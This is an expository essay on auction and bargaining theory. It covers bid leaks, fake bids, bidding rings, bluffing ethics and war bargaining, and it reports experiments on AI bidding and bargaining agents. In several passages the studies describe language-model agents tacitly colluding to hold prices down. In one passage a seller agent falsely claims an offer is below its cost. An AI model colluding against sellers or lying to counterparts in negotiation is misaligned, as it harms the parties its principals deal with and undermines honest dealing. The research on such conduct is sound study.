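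Public procurement gives officials that opportunity. Ivanov and Nesterov (2019), in *Stealed-bid Auctions*, studied small Russian government contracts from 2014 to 2018, for jobs such as repairing a roof or supplying a school kitchen. Firms had at least a week to submit one sealed bid each, and the lowest bid won. A firm that received its rivals' bids would want to bid last, close to the deadline, and only slightly below the lowest bid so far.

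These habits can arise without corruption. Honest firms that fear a leak also have reason to wait, and some bidders reportedly delivered their bids in person just before the deadline. A firm with low costs has more to lose from being undercut, so it may both wait longer and bid lower. Late bids would then win more often even if nobody leaked anything.

Ivanov and Nesterov therefore trained a neural network to tell winners from runners-up, using features such as timing and the margin between bids. They assumed that runners-up were honest, since a firm that knew every bid would seldom come second. To measure how much winners and runners-up differ in fair auctions, they deleted the real winner from each auction, treated the second-placed firm as the winner, and compared it with the third. They attributed any further difference between real winners and runners-up to leaks.

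Ivanov and Nesterov estimated that 8.9% of 271,209 auctions with at least three bidders involved a leak. The same method found leaks in only 0.2% of auctions from which they had removed the winner. An earlier study of the same market, which made stronger assumptions, put the share at 10–11%. The final price is usually well below the buyer's maximum, but in auctions with a leak the discount was smaller by about 10% of that maximum. Ivanov and Nesterov calculated that leaks raised prices by 1.5% overall.

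The 9% estimate was made without court findings or confessions to identify the corrupt auctions, so it depends on the assumption that fair winners differ from runners-up in the same way that second-placed firms differ from third-placed ones. It also leaves out firms that stayed away because they expected a rigged result. The estimate is good evidence that leaks were fairly common, but weaker evidence of their full cost.

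### What the auctioneer can do with a bid

Suppose the bids in a second-price auction are 100 and 60, so the winner should pay 60. An auctioneer who alone sees the bids can invent a third bid of 99 and charge 99, gaining 39. Akbarpour and Li (2020) point out in *Credible Auctions* that this overcharge has an "innocent explanation", because the winner would have seen the same thing if a real rival had bid 99.

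Some auctioneers have used their knowledge of sealed bids to overcharge winners. Akbarpour and Li quote a story from the economist David Lucking-Reiley about a Connecticut stamp auctioneer who received some high bids by post from an elderly customer who trusted him. The auctioneer charged the man his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. The auctioneer's wife, who ran the business with him, was furious. Some online advertising exchanges did something similar by raising the minimum price after the bids arrived.

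Bidders who expect this will stop bidding truthfully. Return to Ann and Ben, and suppose they think there is a probability q that the auctioneer will charge the winner their own bid. Their best bid is then

v / (1 + q).

If bidders trust the auctioneer completely, they bid their full value. If they expect cheating a quarter of the time, they bid 80% of it, and if they expect it every time, they bid half, as in a first-price auction. The expected price is 33.3 in every case, so an auctioneer profits from false bids only while bidders underestimate how often they occur. An honest auctioneer whom bidders distrust receives less than 33.3, and bidders lose the main advantage of the second-price rule, which is not having to guess what others will do. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) adds that suspicious bidders may stay away.

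In *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?* (1990), Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn attribute the rarity of second-price sealed-bid auctions partly to fear of cheating, but more to bidders' reluctance to reveal their true values. A truthful bid shows the auctioneer the most the bidder would pay. Even an honest auctioneer can use that figure to set the minimum price next time, and a supplier who learns how profitable a contract is may ask for more.

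First-price auctions, which Vickrey called "automatically self-policing", avoid the false-bid problem because no one else's bid affects the winner's price. Akbarpour and Li prove that, under standard assumptions, an auction that maximises the seller's revenue and charges only the winner cannot combine a single round of sealed bids, a simple reason to bid truthfully, and no incentive for the auctioneer to cheat. First-price auctions lack the simple reason to bid truthfully, and second-price auctions give the auctioneer an incentive to cheat. An open auction, in which the price rises until one bidder remains, avoids both problems but requires many rounds.

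The open auction works because the auctioneer never learns the winner's value. With values of 100 and 60, the second bidder drops out at 60 and the sale ends. The auctioneer could invent a bid of 80, but she does not know whether the remaining bidder would go higher or leave her with an unsold item. If she could read the figure of 100 in a software agent's instructions, she could invent that bid without risk, and the bidder would lose his protection. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that the seller's own secrets matter too, because when only she knows what the item is worth to her, even the best first-price auction gives her an incentive to break the rules, though an open ascending auction can still work.

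If bidders could read the auctioneer's mind, they could confirm that somebody really had bid 60, which would solve the problem of false bids. A second-price auction could then be sealed, truthful and honest at once. It would also withstand the kind of leak that gave Ben his advantage. But the auctioneer must commit to a minimum price before she reads the bids. Otherwise she can openly set it at 99 without needing a false bid. Cryptographic sealing can enforce that order even without mind reading.

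### Why rings prefer open bidding

Suppose Ann and Ben form a ring before a first-price sealed-bid auction and know that the item is worth 90 to Ann and 70 to Ben. They agree that Ann will bid 1 and Ben will bid nothing. If Ben secretly bids slightly more than 1, he gets the item and makes almost 69. Ann finds out only when the auctioneer opens the envelopes, too late to respond.

Ann could promise to pay Ben 69 afterwards if he keeps the agreement. That would leave her with 20, although she would have made 45 if both had bid half their values. Bidding higher would still leave her with about 20, because the payment Ben needs would fall by exactly as much as her price rose. A ring with several members has more people to buy off.

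Marc Robinson pointed out in 1985 that the temptation to cheat on a bidding ring disappears in second-price and open auctions. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that Ann will win an item worth 70 to Ben. In a second-price auction, Ann can bid 90 and pay almost nothing if Ben stays out. If Ben cheats, he has to bid more than 90 to win, and then pay 90 for something worth 70 to him. In an open auction, Ann hears his bid and raises hers. A first-price sealed-bid auction protects the seller by hiding the ring members' bids from one another until it is too late to retaliate.

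If Ann could read Ben's bidding plan before the deadline and still change her own, the first-price auction would lose this advantage. She would see that he was about to bid 2 and would bid more. Ben would know this and have no reason to try. The two agents might even submit programs that bid low only if the other program does the same, an example of program equilibrium. The earlier result, that mutual knowledge of values leaves the seller with 33.3, assumed that Ann and Ben would compete. If they can also read each other's plans, they can agree not to, and the price falls to whatever minimum the seller has set.

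A well-chosen minimum price limits how much the seller loses to a ring. When Ann and Ben compete, the best minimum is 50, which brings in 41.7 on average. If they form a ring and the seller knows it, the best minimum is about 58, which brings in 38.5. The larger harm is that the item then goes unsold a third of the time instead of a quarter, even though both bidders want it.

A ring also has problems other than secret cheating. *Recurrent losers* (2026), a study of public procurement, notes that members must also agree on who will win, compensate the losers and keep outsiders from bidding. Historically, new entrants and trouble renegotiating the agreement have threatened cartels more than secret cheating has. Readable plans would make renegotiation easier, but they would not stop an outsider from bidding 50 for an item the ring hoped to buy for 1.

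### Signals in spectrum auctions and sealed bids for timber

Klemperer (2002) criticises much of auction theory as a poor guide to practical design because it takes the number of bidders as given and assumes that they do not cooperate. In radio spectrum sales, for example, governments have often sold many licences at once by open bidding over several rounds, which lets bidders send each other messages.

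In 1999 Germany sold ten blocks of spectrum in an auction that required each new bid to be at least 10% higher than the last. The two serious bidders were Mannesmann and T-Mobil. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Adding 10% to 18.18 gives 20. T-Mobil bid 20 million on the first five blocks and left the others alone, and the auction ended after two rounds. T-Mobil later said that there had been no agreement, but that it had interpreted Mannesmann's first bid as an offer to split the blocks equally.

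Bidders can also send threats. In an American auction of 1996–97, US West wanted McLeod to stop competing for licence 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. It outbid McLeod on two licences in Iowa with bids that ended in 378, and McLeod gave up on Rochester. A single round of sealed bids would have prevented both messages, because neither company could have read the signal in time to act on it.

Sealed bidding can also attract competitors who would otherwise not bid. The US Forest Service has sold timber through both open and sealed auctions. Athey, Levin and Seira compared the results in 2011 and found, in a passage that Akbarpour and Li quote, that sealed auctions "attract more small bidders, shift the allocation toward these bidders", and can also raise more money. In an open auction, a large mill can answer every bid from a small firm, so the small firm has little hope of winning unless it values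 the timber more. In a sealed first-price auction, the large mill has to decide how far below its own valuation to bid without knowing who else has bid, and a small firm sometimes wins because the large mill bid too low. The drawback is that the timber may then go to a buyer who values it less.

### AI bidders that never see each other's plans

AI bidders can keep prices down without reading one another's plans. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4-based agents bid against each other in repeated first-price auctions. Both agents valued the item at v, so competition should have driven their bids up to about v. After each of 300 rounds, both agents learned whether they had won and the bid needed to win.

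The researchers told all the agents to maximise long-run profit and said nothing about cooperating. They also told half the agents that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other half that higher bids win more often. Agents in the first group made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value per round, compared with 0.6% in the second. Since there were two bidders, the seller received about 77% of the item's value from the first group and almost 99% from the second, so a harmless-looking difference in wording reduced the price by more than a fifth.

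That auction experiment had only 24 runs and used a model from 2023. In a related experiment with agents as sellers, the newer GPT-5.2 still charged about halfway between the competitive and the monopoly price. Other results suggest that such cooperation depends heavily on circumstances. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents lowered their bids together over ten rounds, but they had been instructed to seek cooperation and to punish rivals who exploited them. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found that learning agents kept prices above the competitive level without any such instructions, particularly where the network limited how much power could flow. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), AI sellers generally charged low prices when they were simply instructed to avoid collusion, without being told how. *Evaluating LLM Agent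 Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) looked for collusion in auctions where buyers and sellers both name prices.

A low price does not prove that agents have formed a bidding ring. It also matters whether they would retaliate against an agent that started to bid higher. If they would not, they may just be bad at competing, and a better bidder could take business from them.

Sealing the bids does not help much if the bidders think alike. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, explain why similarity alone can hurt a seller. If two bidders' bids are each spread evenly between 0 and 100, the higher bid averages 66.7 when the bids are independent but 50 when they are always identical. Each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases, so an auditor who examines one bidder at a time cannot detect the difference.

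To test whether this happens in practice, Xu and colleagues created 60 bidding agents by giving 20 language models from 19 developers three different prompts each. The agents never communicated. The researchers removed the part of each agent's bids that an auditor could have predicted from the item's features, then compared what was left. The correlation averaged 0.053 between agents running on the same model and 0.0001 between agents on different models. The same-model correlation disappeared when the researchers made the models' answers more random.

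A correlation of 0.053 is small, and Xu and colleagues do not use it to estimate a seller's losses. Their larger estimates come from Ethereum's block auctions, where the bids of apparently separate firms often move together for lawful reasons. They calculate that five colluding bidders there could take between 4.6% and 10.6% of the seller's revenue without standing out, but only if their bids were correlated at about 0.5 to 0.9. The experiment is better evidence that shared models can weaken competition than that they already do so on a large scale. It also suggests that a firm that knows which model its rival uses could predict the rival's sealed bid by running its own copy with a guess at the rival's instructions.

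### The case for publishing bids

Investigators need to see bids to catch any of this. Ivanov and Nesterov could look for leaks only because Russia published every bid and its arrival time. According to *Recurrent losers*, most statistical tests for cover bidding, in which ring members submit bids designed to lose, rely on the amounts of the losing bids, which procurement records do not always include. Xu and colleagues used public data to work out that 40 bidding identities on Ethereum belonged to 23 operators. Grouping the identities by operator made the market look about three and a half times as concentrated on a standard index. They think regulators should count independent bidders this way, since a secret ring's bids can look the same as those of one firm with several accounts.

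Bids published after the deadline come too late for a favoured firm to undercut, but they help a ring that operates over many auctions, because members can punish anyone who cheated the next time they bid. Akbarpour and Li mention this as a reason for auction houses to keep the winner's name secret. The agents in the GPT-4 experiment also learned after every round how much they would have needed to bid to win, which gave them a figure to coordinate on.

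A procurement office could give the full record to an auditor at once and release it to everyone else a year or two later. Ring members would then have to wait to find out who had cheated. But the auditor would have the same kind of private access that corrupt officials sold in Russia. Until the records came out, nobody outside the government could check whether the auditor was doing the job.

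## Bluffing about one's limits in negotiation

A seller with only one interested buyer cannot rely on rival bids to raise the price. The price then depends heavily on what each side believes about the other's limit. This limit, which economists call the reservation price, is the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would take. If a homeowner would take $80,000 and a buyer would pay $95,000, any price in between leaves both better off than walking away. Within this range of possible agreement, every dollar one side gains comes from the other.

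Carson (1993), in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, imagines a homeowner who would accept $80,000 but tells a buyer that $90,000 is absolutely the lowest price he will take. This is a bluff, a false statement about his own limit. He could instead refuse to name his lowest price, and Carson knows of no serious argument that this is wrong. Or he could lie about a fact, for example by saying that a leaking roof is sound.

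Inventing a rival offer is closer to lying about the roof than to bluffing, because the offer either exists or it does not. Carson once watched a car salesman apparently do this. A colleague across an almost empty showroom dialled a number, the salesman's phone rang, and the salesman told Carson and his wife that a "Mr. Smith" was offering $3,500 for the car they wanted.

### Trades lost to exaggeration

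Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, worked out how much a buyer and a seller would exaggerate if each knew only their own limit. In their best-known example, the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v each lie between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. Both write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise there is no deal. Taking 1 to be $100, neither side can do better by changing strategy when

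seller's price = 2c/3 + $25

buyer's price = 2v/3 + $8.33.

A seller whose cost is $30 faces a buyer whose offer is equally likely to be anything from $8.33 to $75. If the offer is at least her asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two. If she honestly asks for $30, she sells 67.5% of the time at an average price of $41.25, so her expected profit is $7.59. Her best asking price is $45, which lowers her chance of a sale to 45% but raises the average price to $52.50 and her expected profit to $10.13.

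If the buyer values the item at $60, he offers $48.33 and they trade at $46.67. If he values it at $50, he offers only $41.67 and they don't trade, although a deal would have gained them $20 in total.

Under the two formulas, the buyer and seller trade only if v exceeds c by at least $25. Half of all pairs could gain from trading, but only 28% of all pairs do. The pairs that miss out are those with the least to gain, about $12 on average, compared with $50 for the pairs that trade. The pairs therefore realise about 84% of the possible gains.

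The same rules can produce a worse result. If both sides expect $50 to be the only acceptable price, sellers with costs below $50 will ask for $50 and buyers with values above $50 will offer it. Only a quarter of pairs then trade, realising 75% of the possible gains.

### Why better rules cannot recover every trade

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other procedure can beat 84% in this example. Their general theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one object that they cannot divide, under these conditions:

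- Each side knows its own valuation but only the odds for the other's, and the two valuations are unrelated.
- Each valuation could fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both sides care only about their expected gain in money.
- Either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
- Nobody else contributes money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can ensure that the two sides trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

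The proof covers every possible procedure. Both sides could tell a broker their limits in confidence and have the broker bargain for each of them exactly as they would have themselves. Neither would have a reason to lie, because a lie would only make the broker bargain badly for them. So if any procedure could secure every worthwhile trade, one based on honest reports could too.

But getting both sides to report their limits honestly requires a subsidy. The simplest way to get an honest report from the seller is to pay her the buyer's full value, so that her report affects only whether she sells. Likewise, the buyer should pay only the seller's cost. If the cost is $30 and the value is $60, the buyer pays $30 and the seller receives $60, so someone else has to supply the other $30. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's example, this shortfall averages $16.67 per pair, which equals the average gain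 per pair when every worthwhile trade happens, and no cheaper scheme makes all those trades happen. A broker who wanted to make a profit would have to restrict trade instead. The most profitable scheme lets a pair trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $50, which is true of one pair in eight.

Private limits don't always prevent worthwhile trades. If the seller's cost is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's value is either $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 secures every worthwhile trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption that people's wealth has no effect on what they would pay. It finds that efficient trade is possible if people want the good more as they get richer and private information does not affect their preferences too strongly.

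### Who gains when limits are visible

The theorem no longer applies if each side can read and verify the other's limit. The total gain may then rise, but who receives it depends on which side can read the other's limit.

| Who knows the limits | Pairs that trade | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side knows only its own | 28% | $7.03 | $7.03 |
| Both know both, and they split the difference | 50% | $8.33 | $8.33 |
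| The seller knows both and names a final price | 50% | $16.67 | $0 |
| The buyer knows both and names a final price | 50% | $0 | $16.67 |

Concealing limits protects each side's share of the gains but prevents some trades. If only the seller revealed her limit, say $30, she could expect an offer of $30, so neither side wants to reveal its limit first. If both limits became visible at once, the average total gain would rise from $14.06 to $16.67. Making only one side's limit visible would raise the total just as much, but that side would get none of it. If that side had to spend any time or money to negotiate, it would stay away, and there would be no trades.

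Some people would lose from transparency even if it were mutual. A seller with no costs makes $28.13 on average when limits are hidden, because buyers take her for a typical seller. She makes only $25 on average when both limits are visible and the two sides split the difference. In this example, secrecy is better for any seller whose cost is below about $15 and any buyer whose value is above about $85. The people with the most to gain from trading therefore have a reason to oppose openness, even though it would help the average buyer and seller.

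### Bargaining when the stakes are known

People who know everything about each other's position may still disagree about what split is fair. In *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1979) tested how such knowledge affects bargaining. Pairs of subjects bargained anonymously through computer terminals over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning his or her own cash prize, and if the pair failed to agree, both got nothing. The leading theories of bargaining predicted an even split whatever the prizes were, because in those theories only each player's chance of winning mattered.

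*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reports a game in which two players bargained over how to divide lottery tickets, with one player able to win $1.25 and the other $3.75. Players who knew only their own prize divided the tickets almost evenly. When both knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize received about 67 tickets on average and the other about 33, which was most of the way from an even split to the 75-25 split that would have given them equal expected winnings. Only 11 pairs played with full information and eight without it, but the difference was large and statistically significant.

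Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested whose knowledge of the prizes affected the agreement. Two players divided 100 lottery tickets, each worth a 1% chance of winning the holder's prize, which was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. The experimenters varied who knew both prizes and whether each player knew what the other had been told. According to Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, agreements clustered around an even split when the $5 player did not know the other prize. When the $5 player did know it, a second cluster appeared, with 80 tickets for the $5 player and 20 for the other, which gave each an expected $4. Whether the $20 player knew both prizes made little difference.

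Talks broke down most often, 33% of the time, when the $5 player knew both prizes, the $20 player knew only one, and the $5 player didn't know that the other was less informed. When a $5 player asked for more tickets because of the small prize, the $20 player honestly didn't believe it, and the $5 player couldn't tell this disbelief from a bargaining tactic. When players were unsure who knew what, these breakdowns cancelled out the better terms that informed $5 players obtained, so their average winnings did not rise.

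These experiments revealed players' stakes, but nobody had a hidden limit, because everyone knew that both players would get nothing if they failed to agree. The experiments therefore cannot show how many trades visible limits would save. They do suggest that partial transparency can cause breakdowns that full transparency would prevent, because with full transparency the $20 player in the worst case would have known that the $5 player was telling the truth.

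They also show that people draw on information that standard theory treats as irrelevant. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews another experiment, in which players learned the size of each other's prizes in chips but not what the other's chips were worth in cash. They went back to splitting the tickets about evenly. Roth and Schoumaker explain that knowing the cash prizes changes what each side expects the other to accept. They imagine someone who has won 80% of the money in a long series of games secretly rigged in his favour. A new opponent who knows about this record but not the rigging would take a risk by demanding more than 20%. A record of past bargains could therefore influence the split even between agents with no secret limits.

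### Carr's poker game and its critics

In *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968), Albert Carr defended bluffing by arguing that business is a game with its own rules. Nobody condemns a poker player for bluffing, because everyone at the table expects it. Carr thought that business people likewise accept practices that break ordinary moral rules, such as the duty to tell the whole truth, and that anyone who refuses to go along is at a serious disadvantage.

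The poker analogy for bluffing in negotiation depends on why poker players are allowed to bluff. Lee (2006), in *The Poker Analogy (Carr)*, asks which features of poker, if any, make ordinary morality inapplicable, and whether business shares them. Consent is one plausible candidate. Poker players choose to play and know the rules beforehand, but many people who have to negotiate, such as tenants facing eviction, have no real choice and may not know what counts as a normal bluff.

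Critics have also attacked Carr's comparison of business to poker in other ways. Carson points out that poker players usually bluff without words, by raising on a weak hand or looking pleased with a bad card, whereas bluffing in business often means saying something false. *Of Dice and Men*, a paper on business as a game, objects that Carr treats poker as typical of all games, although only some involve bluffing. It also argues that he confuses business as a whole with one player's view of it. The philosopher Norman Gillespie replied to Carr that business is only part of a wider ethical domain. On this view, the fact that everyone in business bluffs does not settle whether the rules should allow it.

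Carson's defence of bluffing is narrower than Carr's. He defines a lie as a deliberate false statement whose truth the speaker guarantees, and argues that people seldom guarantee what they say about their limits. In an earlier paper with Richard Wokutch and Kent Murrmann, he had classed such statements as lies. In both papers he concludes that bluffing is usually acceptable if you have good reason to think the other side is bluffing too, and usually wrong otherwise. He compares such bluffing to self-defence.

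A bluff can do harm even when the listener doubts it. Carson notes that it may panic the listener into a rash offer or provoke a reply that reveals the listener's limit. His justification for bluffing depends partly on people's inability to read each other. If a seller could see that a buyer was stating his limit honestly, she would not need to bluff in self-defense.

### What lawyers may say about a settlement

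American legal ethics draws much the same line between limits and facts. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. The official comment exempts estimates of price or value and "a party's intentions as to an acceptable settlement of a claim", because negotiators do not ordinarily treat them as statements of material fact.

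Todd (2016), in *D.C. Rule 4.1*, illustrates the rule with an opera singer whose lawyer is negotiating a one-year contract. The State Bar of California's *Formal Opinion Interim No. 12-0007* (2014) reaches similar conclusions about a car accident claim, although California had no equivalent of Rule 4.1 at the time and relied on its own law against deceit.

| What the lawyer does | The truth | Allowed? |
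|---|---|---|
| Says the singer will not take a penny less than $200,000 | She would take $175,000 | Yes |
| Says she earned close to 150,000 for the role last time | She earned the equivalent of $75,000 | No |
| Keeps quiet about her illness | She will almost certainly be unable to sing after six months | No |
| Says the accident victim will never settle for less than $375,000 | The victim would accept $175,000 | Yes |
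| Says the other driver's insurance covers only $50,000 | It covers $500,000 | No |

Withholding information can also be deceptive. Todd regards the silence of the singer's lawyer about her illness as a misrepresentation, because an opera house that signs a one-year contract assumes that the singer will be able to perform. But the opera house's lawyer may keep quiet about a rumour that a developer wants to buy and demolish the building, since the sale is only a possibility.

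Lawyers sometimes have a duty to conceal. The State Bar of California warns that revealing a client's true limit could break confidentiality rules. According to *Done Deal* (Washington State Bar News, 2022), a lawyer need not disclose weaknesses in a client's case and usually may not volunteer them without the client's consent. A summary by the law firm McGuireWoods explains that the American Bar Association gives lawyers less leeway to make untrue statements when they act as mediators.

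Lawyers do not always apply these rules well. Todd cites a 2011 survey in which Art Hinshaw and Jess Alberts asked more than 700 practising lawyers how they would respond to two versions of a client's request to hide a material fact during settlement talks. Half said they would refuse both, nearly a third said they would agree to at least one, and the rest were unsure.

The exemption makes sense only while negotiators give little weight to unverified claims about limits. If agents could prove their clients' limits, a false proof would look more like a lie about insurance cover than like a bluff.

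### Why states misstate their strength

Bluffing can lead to war as well as lost sales. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war destroys things that both sides value. If they could foresee the likely outcome, they could agree to a similar division without fighting. One of his answers is that each state has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and has reason to misstate both to get a better deal.

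Suppose countries A and B both claim territory worth 100, and a war would cost each 10. If A has a 60% chance of winning, it can expect 50 from a war and B can expect 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than fighting. But suppose there is one chance in four that A has secretly built weapons that raise its chance of winning to 80%. With those weapons, A would expect 70 from a war and B only 10.

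B has to make a final offer without knowing whether A has the weapons. Offering 70 would avoid war and leave B with 30. Offering 50 leaves B with 50 if A is weak and 10 if A is strong, an average of 40. B therefore offers 50, and one time in four A is strong and they fight a war that both could have avoided. A strong A cannot prevent this just by saying it is strong, because a weak A would say the same to get the extra 20. If B could verify A's strength, it would offer a strong A 70, and there would be no war.

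But proof can be dangerous to the side that gives it, as Fearon recognised. An inspection that confirms a country's strength can also show an enemy where to attack. Suppose A's new weapons are hidden missile launchers, and B, once shown them, could destroy enough to cut A's chance of winning to 50%. War would then be worth only 40 to A, so B could offer 40, which is less than it offers when it thinks A is probably weak. A would rather keep the launchers hidden and risk a war.

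Secrecy can also protect a weak country. If B thought there was a 60% chance that A was strong, it would offer 70 rather than risk a war, and a weak A would receive the same offer. No war would occur in that case with or without inspection, but inspection would reduce the offer to a weak A by 20.

Fearon also argues that states may fight because they cannot trust each other to keep an agreement. Even if a country knows exactly how strong its rival is, it may attack now if the rival is growing stronger, because it expects the rival to demand more later. Reading the rival's current plans would not remove that fear if a future government could change them.

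## AI agents bargaining with each other's limits in view

A buyer and a seller who can see each other's limits know whether a deal is possible, but they still have to agree on a price. Theorists usually assume that they split the difference, or that one of them can name a final price. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues studied what AI agents do when they have to settle the price themselves (*Who Should Know What?*, 2026). They tested ten language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in three kinds of market, told each agent to maximise its own gain, and varied how much it knew about the others. In the main experiments, all the agents in a market ran on the same model.

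| Setting | Least information | Coarse information adds | Full information adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double auction: three buyers and three sellers each submit one price, all at once | The agent's own value or cost | The ranking of buyers by value and sellers by cost | Everyone's exact value or cost |
| Bargaining: one buyer and one seller take turns over the price of one item | The agent's own limit, and the range from which both limits come | Whether any price would profit both | The other side's exact limit |
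| Trade: two agents swap units of different goods | The agent's own values and both sides' stocks | Which goods the other side prefers | The other side's exact values |

In auctions and trade, the score is the share of the largest possible total gain that the agents achieved. In bargaining, a deal at price p between a seller with cost c and a buyer with value v scores

4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)².

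An even split scores 1 and a failure to agree scores 0. If the seller's cost is 20 and the buyer's value is 80, a price of 50 scores 1 and a price of 70 scores 0.56, although the two sides gain a total of 60 at either price. A low bargaining score can therefore come from lopsided deals rather than failures to agree.

### Profitable trades that fail

The double auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price, and each agent gets only one try. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 realised 94.6% of the possible gains with coarse information, but only 64.1% with full information. The share fell from 97.4% to 62.1% for Grok 4.7, from 98.9% to 91.0% for GPT-5.1, and only from 93.6% to 92.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. Of the ten models, only Gemini 3.7 Flash did not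 do worse with full information.

The right buyers and sellers still found each other. If every profitable pair had traded, the agents would have achieved more than 99% of the possible gains with either level of information. But under full information, sellers on every model set their asking prices further above their costs, and buyers on all but one model bid further below their values. As a result, many pairs failed to trade.

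To see why, take a seller with a cost of 20 and a buyer with a value of 80, each of whom knows both figures. If the seller expects a bid of 70, she does best to ask for 70, and a buyer who expects her to ask for 70 does best to bid exactly that. The same is true of 30, 50 or any other price between 20 and 80. Each price is stable once both sides expect it, but the rules give them no reason to expect one rather than another. If they consider only 30 and 70, the possible results are:

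| | Buyer bids 30 | Buyer bids 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller asks 30** | Price 30: seller gains 10, buyer gains 50 | Price 50: each gains 30 |
| **Seller asks 70** | No deal: both gain nothing | Price 70: seller gains 50, buyer gains 10 |

When both aim high, they lose a gain of 60. If neither can guess which price the other expects, the stable pattern is for each to aim high two-thirds of the time. They then fail to trade 44% of the time and realise 56% of the possible gain on average. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's example, buyers and sellers who could not see each other's limits realised about 84%. The two examples differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that traders can do worse when they see each other's limits than when they don't. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that hidden values can make some lost trades unavoidable, but revealing the values prevents those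 losses only if something also selects the price.

The losses fit this explanation. They were concentrated in markets where the smallest gain from a worthwhile trade was 35 to 50, which left agents a lot to bargain over. In those markets, full information reduced the number of completed trades for nine models and made no difference for Sonnet 5. Where the smallest gain was only 2 to 8, several models completed more trades with full information. Losses also occurred when agents faced other models instead of copies of themselves. Erdogan and colleagues paired four of the models with one another, and all six combinations did worse in auctions under full information, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

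### How taking turns selects a price

In the shortest bargaining game, one agent names a price and the other accepts or rejects it, so a first mover who knows both limits can ask for almost all of the gain from a deal. When GPT-5.1 sellers moved first, their share of the gain in completed deals rose from 68.8% under coarse information to 97.3% under full information. When they moved second, their share fell from 27.4% to 0.4%.

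Longer conversations made the deals more even. When the message limit rose from two to six, the average score of completed deals under full information rose from 0.24 to 0.92 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.06 to 0.83 for GPT-6 Sol. With six messages, seven of the ten models scored better under full information than under coarse information.

Grok 4.7 was the clearest exception. Its score fell from 0.71 to 0.17, even though its agents now always reached a deal, up from 80% of the time, and captured all the possible gains. The total gain rose, but most of the money went to whichever agent had moved first.

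Seeing each other's exact limits also prevents a kind of failure that bluffing causes. In one negotiation with hidden limits, a Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 said that an offer of 25 was below its cost. The GPT-5.1 buyer, who valued the item at 26.6, eventually offered 26. The seller rejected this in the last message, repeating its false claim, and gave up a profit of 3.6. A seller who can see that the buyer's limit is 26.6 has no reason to hold out for 34. When the gap between cost and value was this small, all six combinations of different models scored better with full information.

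### When exact values help

In the trade experiments, agents who see a ranking learn which way to trade, and agents who see exact values also learn how much they can demand. In an example market built by Erdogan and colleagues' method, agent A has three apples and one pear, and agent B has one apple and three pears. An apple is worth 5 to A and 55 to B, while a pear is worth 95 to A and 45 to B.

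If A and B swap three apples for three pears, A gains 270 and B gains 30. But A values pears so highly that it would also benefit from giving three apples for a single pear. B would then gain 120 and A only 80, and the total would fall from 300 to 200. B can tell that A would accept such a bad rate if it knows A's exact values, but not if it knows only that A prefers pears.

GPT-6 Sol behaved much as the example suggests. Some of its counteroffers raised the proposer's gain but reduced the total gain. In markets where B had more to gain by bargaining hard, full information increased the number of these counteroffers from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. B's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total, while A's fell by 22.5. Across all the two-good markets, the model's realised gains fell from 97.7% to 90.8%.

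By contrast, Sonnet 5 rose from 72.1% to 85.6%, and GPT-6 Luna from 68.9% to 79.0%. These models had missed good trades when they knew only the rankings, so they had more to learn from exact values than GPT-6 Sol, which had already found almost all the good trades. Luna also made more of the grabbing counteroffers under full information, but its better trades outweighed them.

Good trades are much harder to find with ten goods than with two. In the two-good markets, each agent can simply hand over everything it has in abundance, but in the ten-good markets that achieves only 43–72% of the maximum. Full information improved results for nine models and made little difference for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.1's realised gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%.

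Agents can also learn much about each other's values by talking. When Erdogan and colleagues raised the message limit from two to twelve, GPT-5.1's gains grew by 30.6 percentage points if each agent knew only its own values at the start, but by 2.8 points if it knew everyone's. An agent that asks good questions may therefore need less disclosure, although the other side could lie.

A mediator made better use of exact values than the negotiators did. For four models, a third copy of the same model proposed a trade between the owners of two goods, and each owner privately accepted or rejected it. When the mediator knew all the values, the results came close to the maximum. On the same markets, agents negotiating directly did better with only rankings than with exact values. But the mediator also had a different goal, because it was instructed to maximise the total gain. The experiment cannot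 separate the effect of that goal from the effect of keeping the values from the negotiators.

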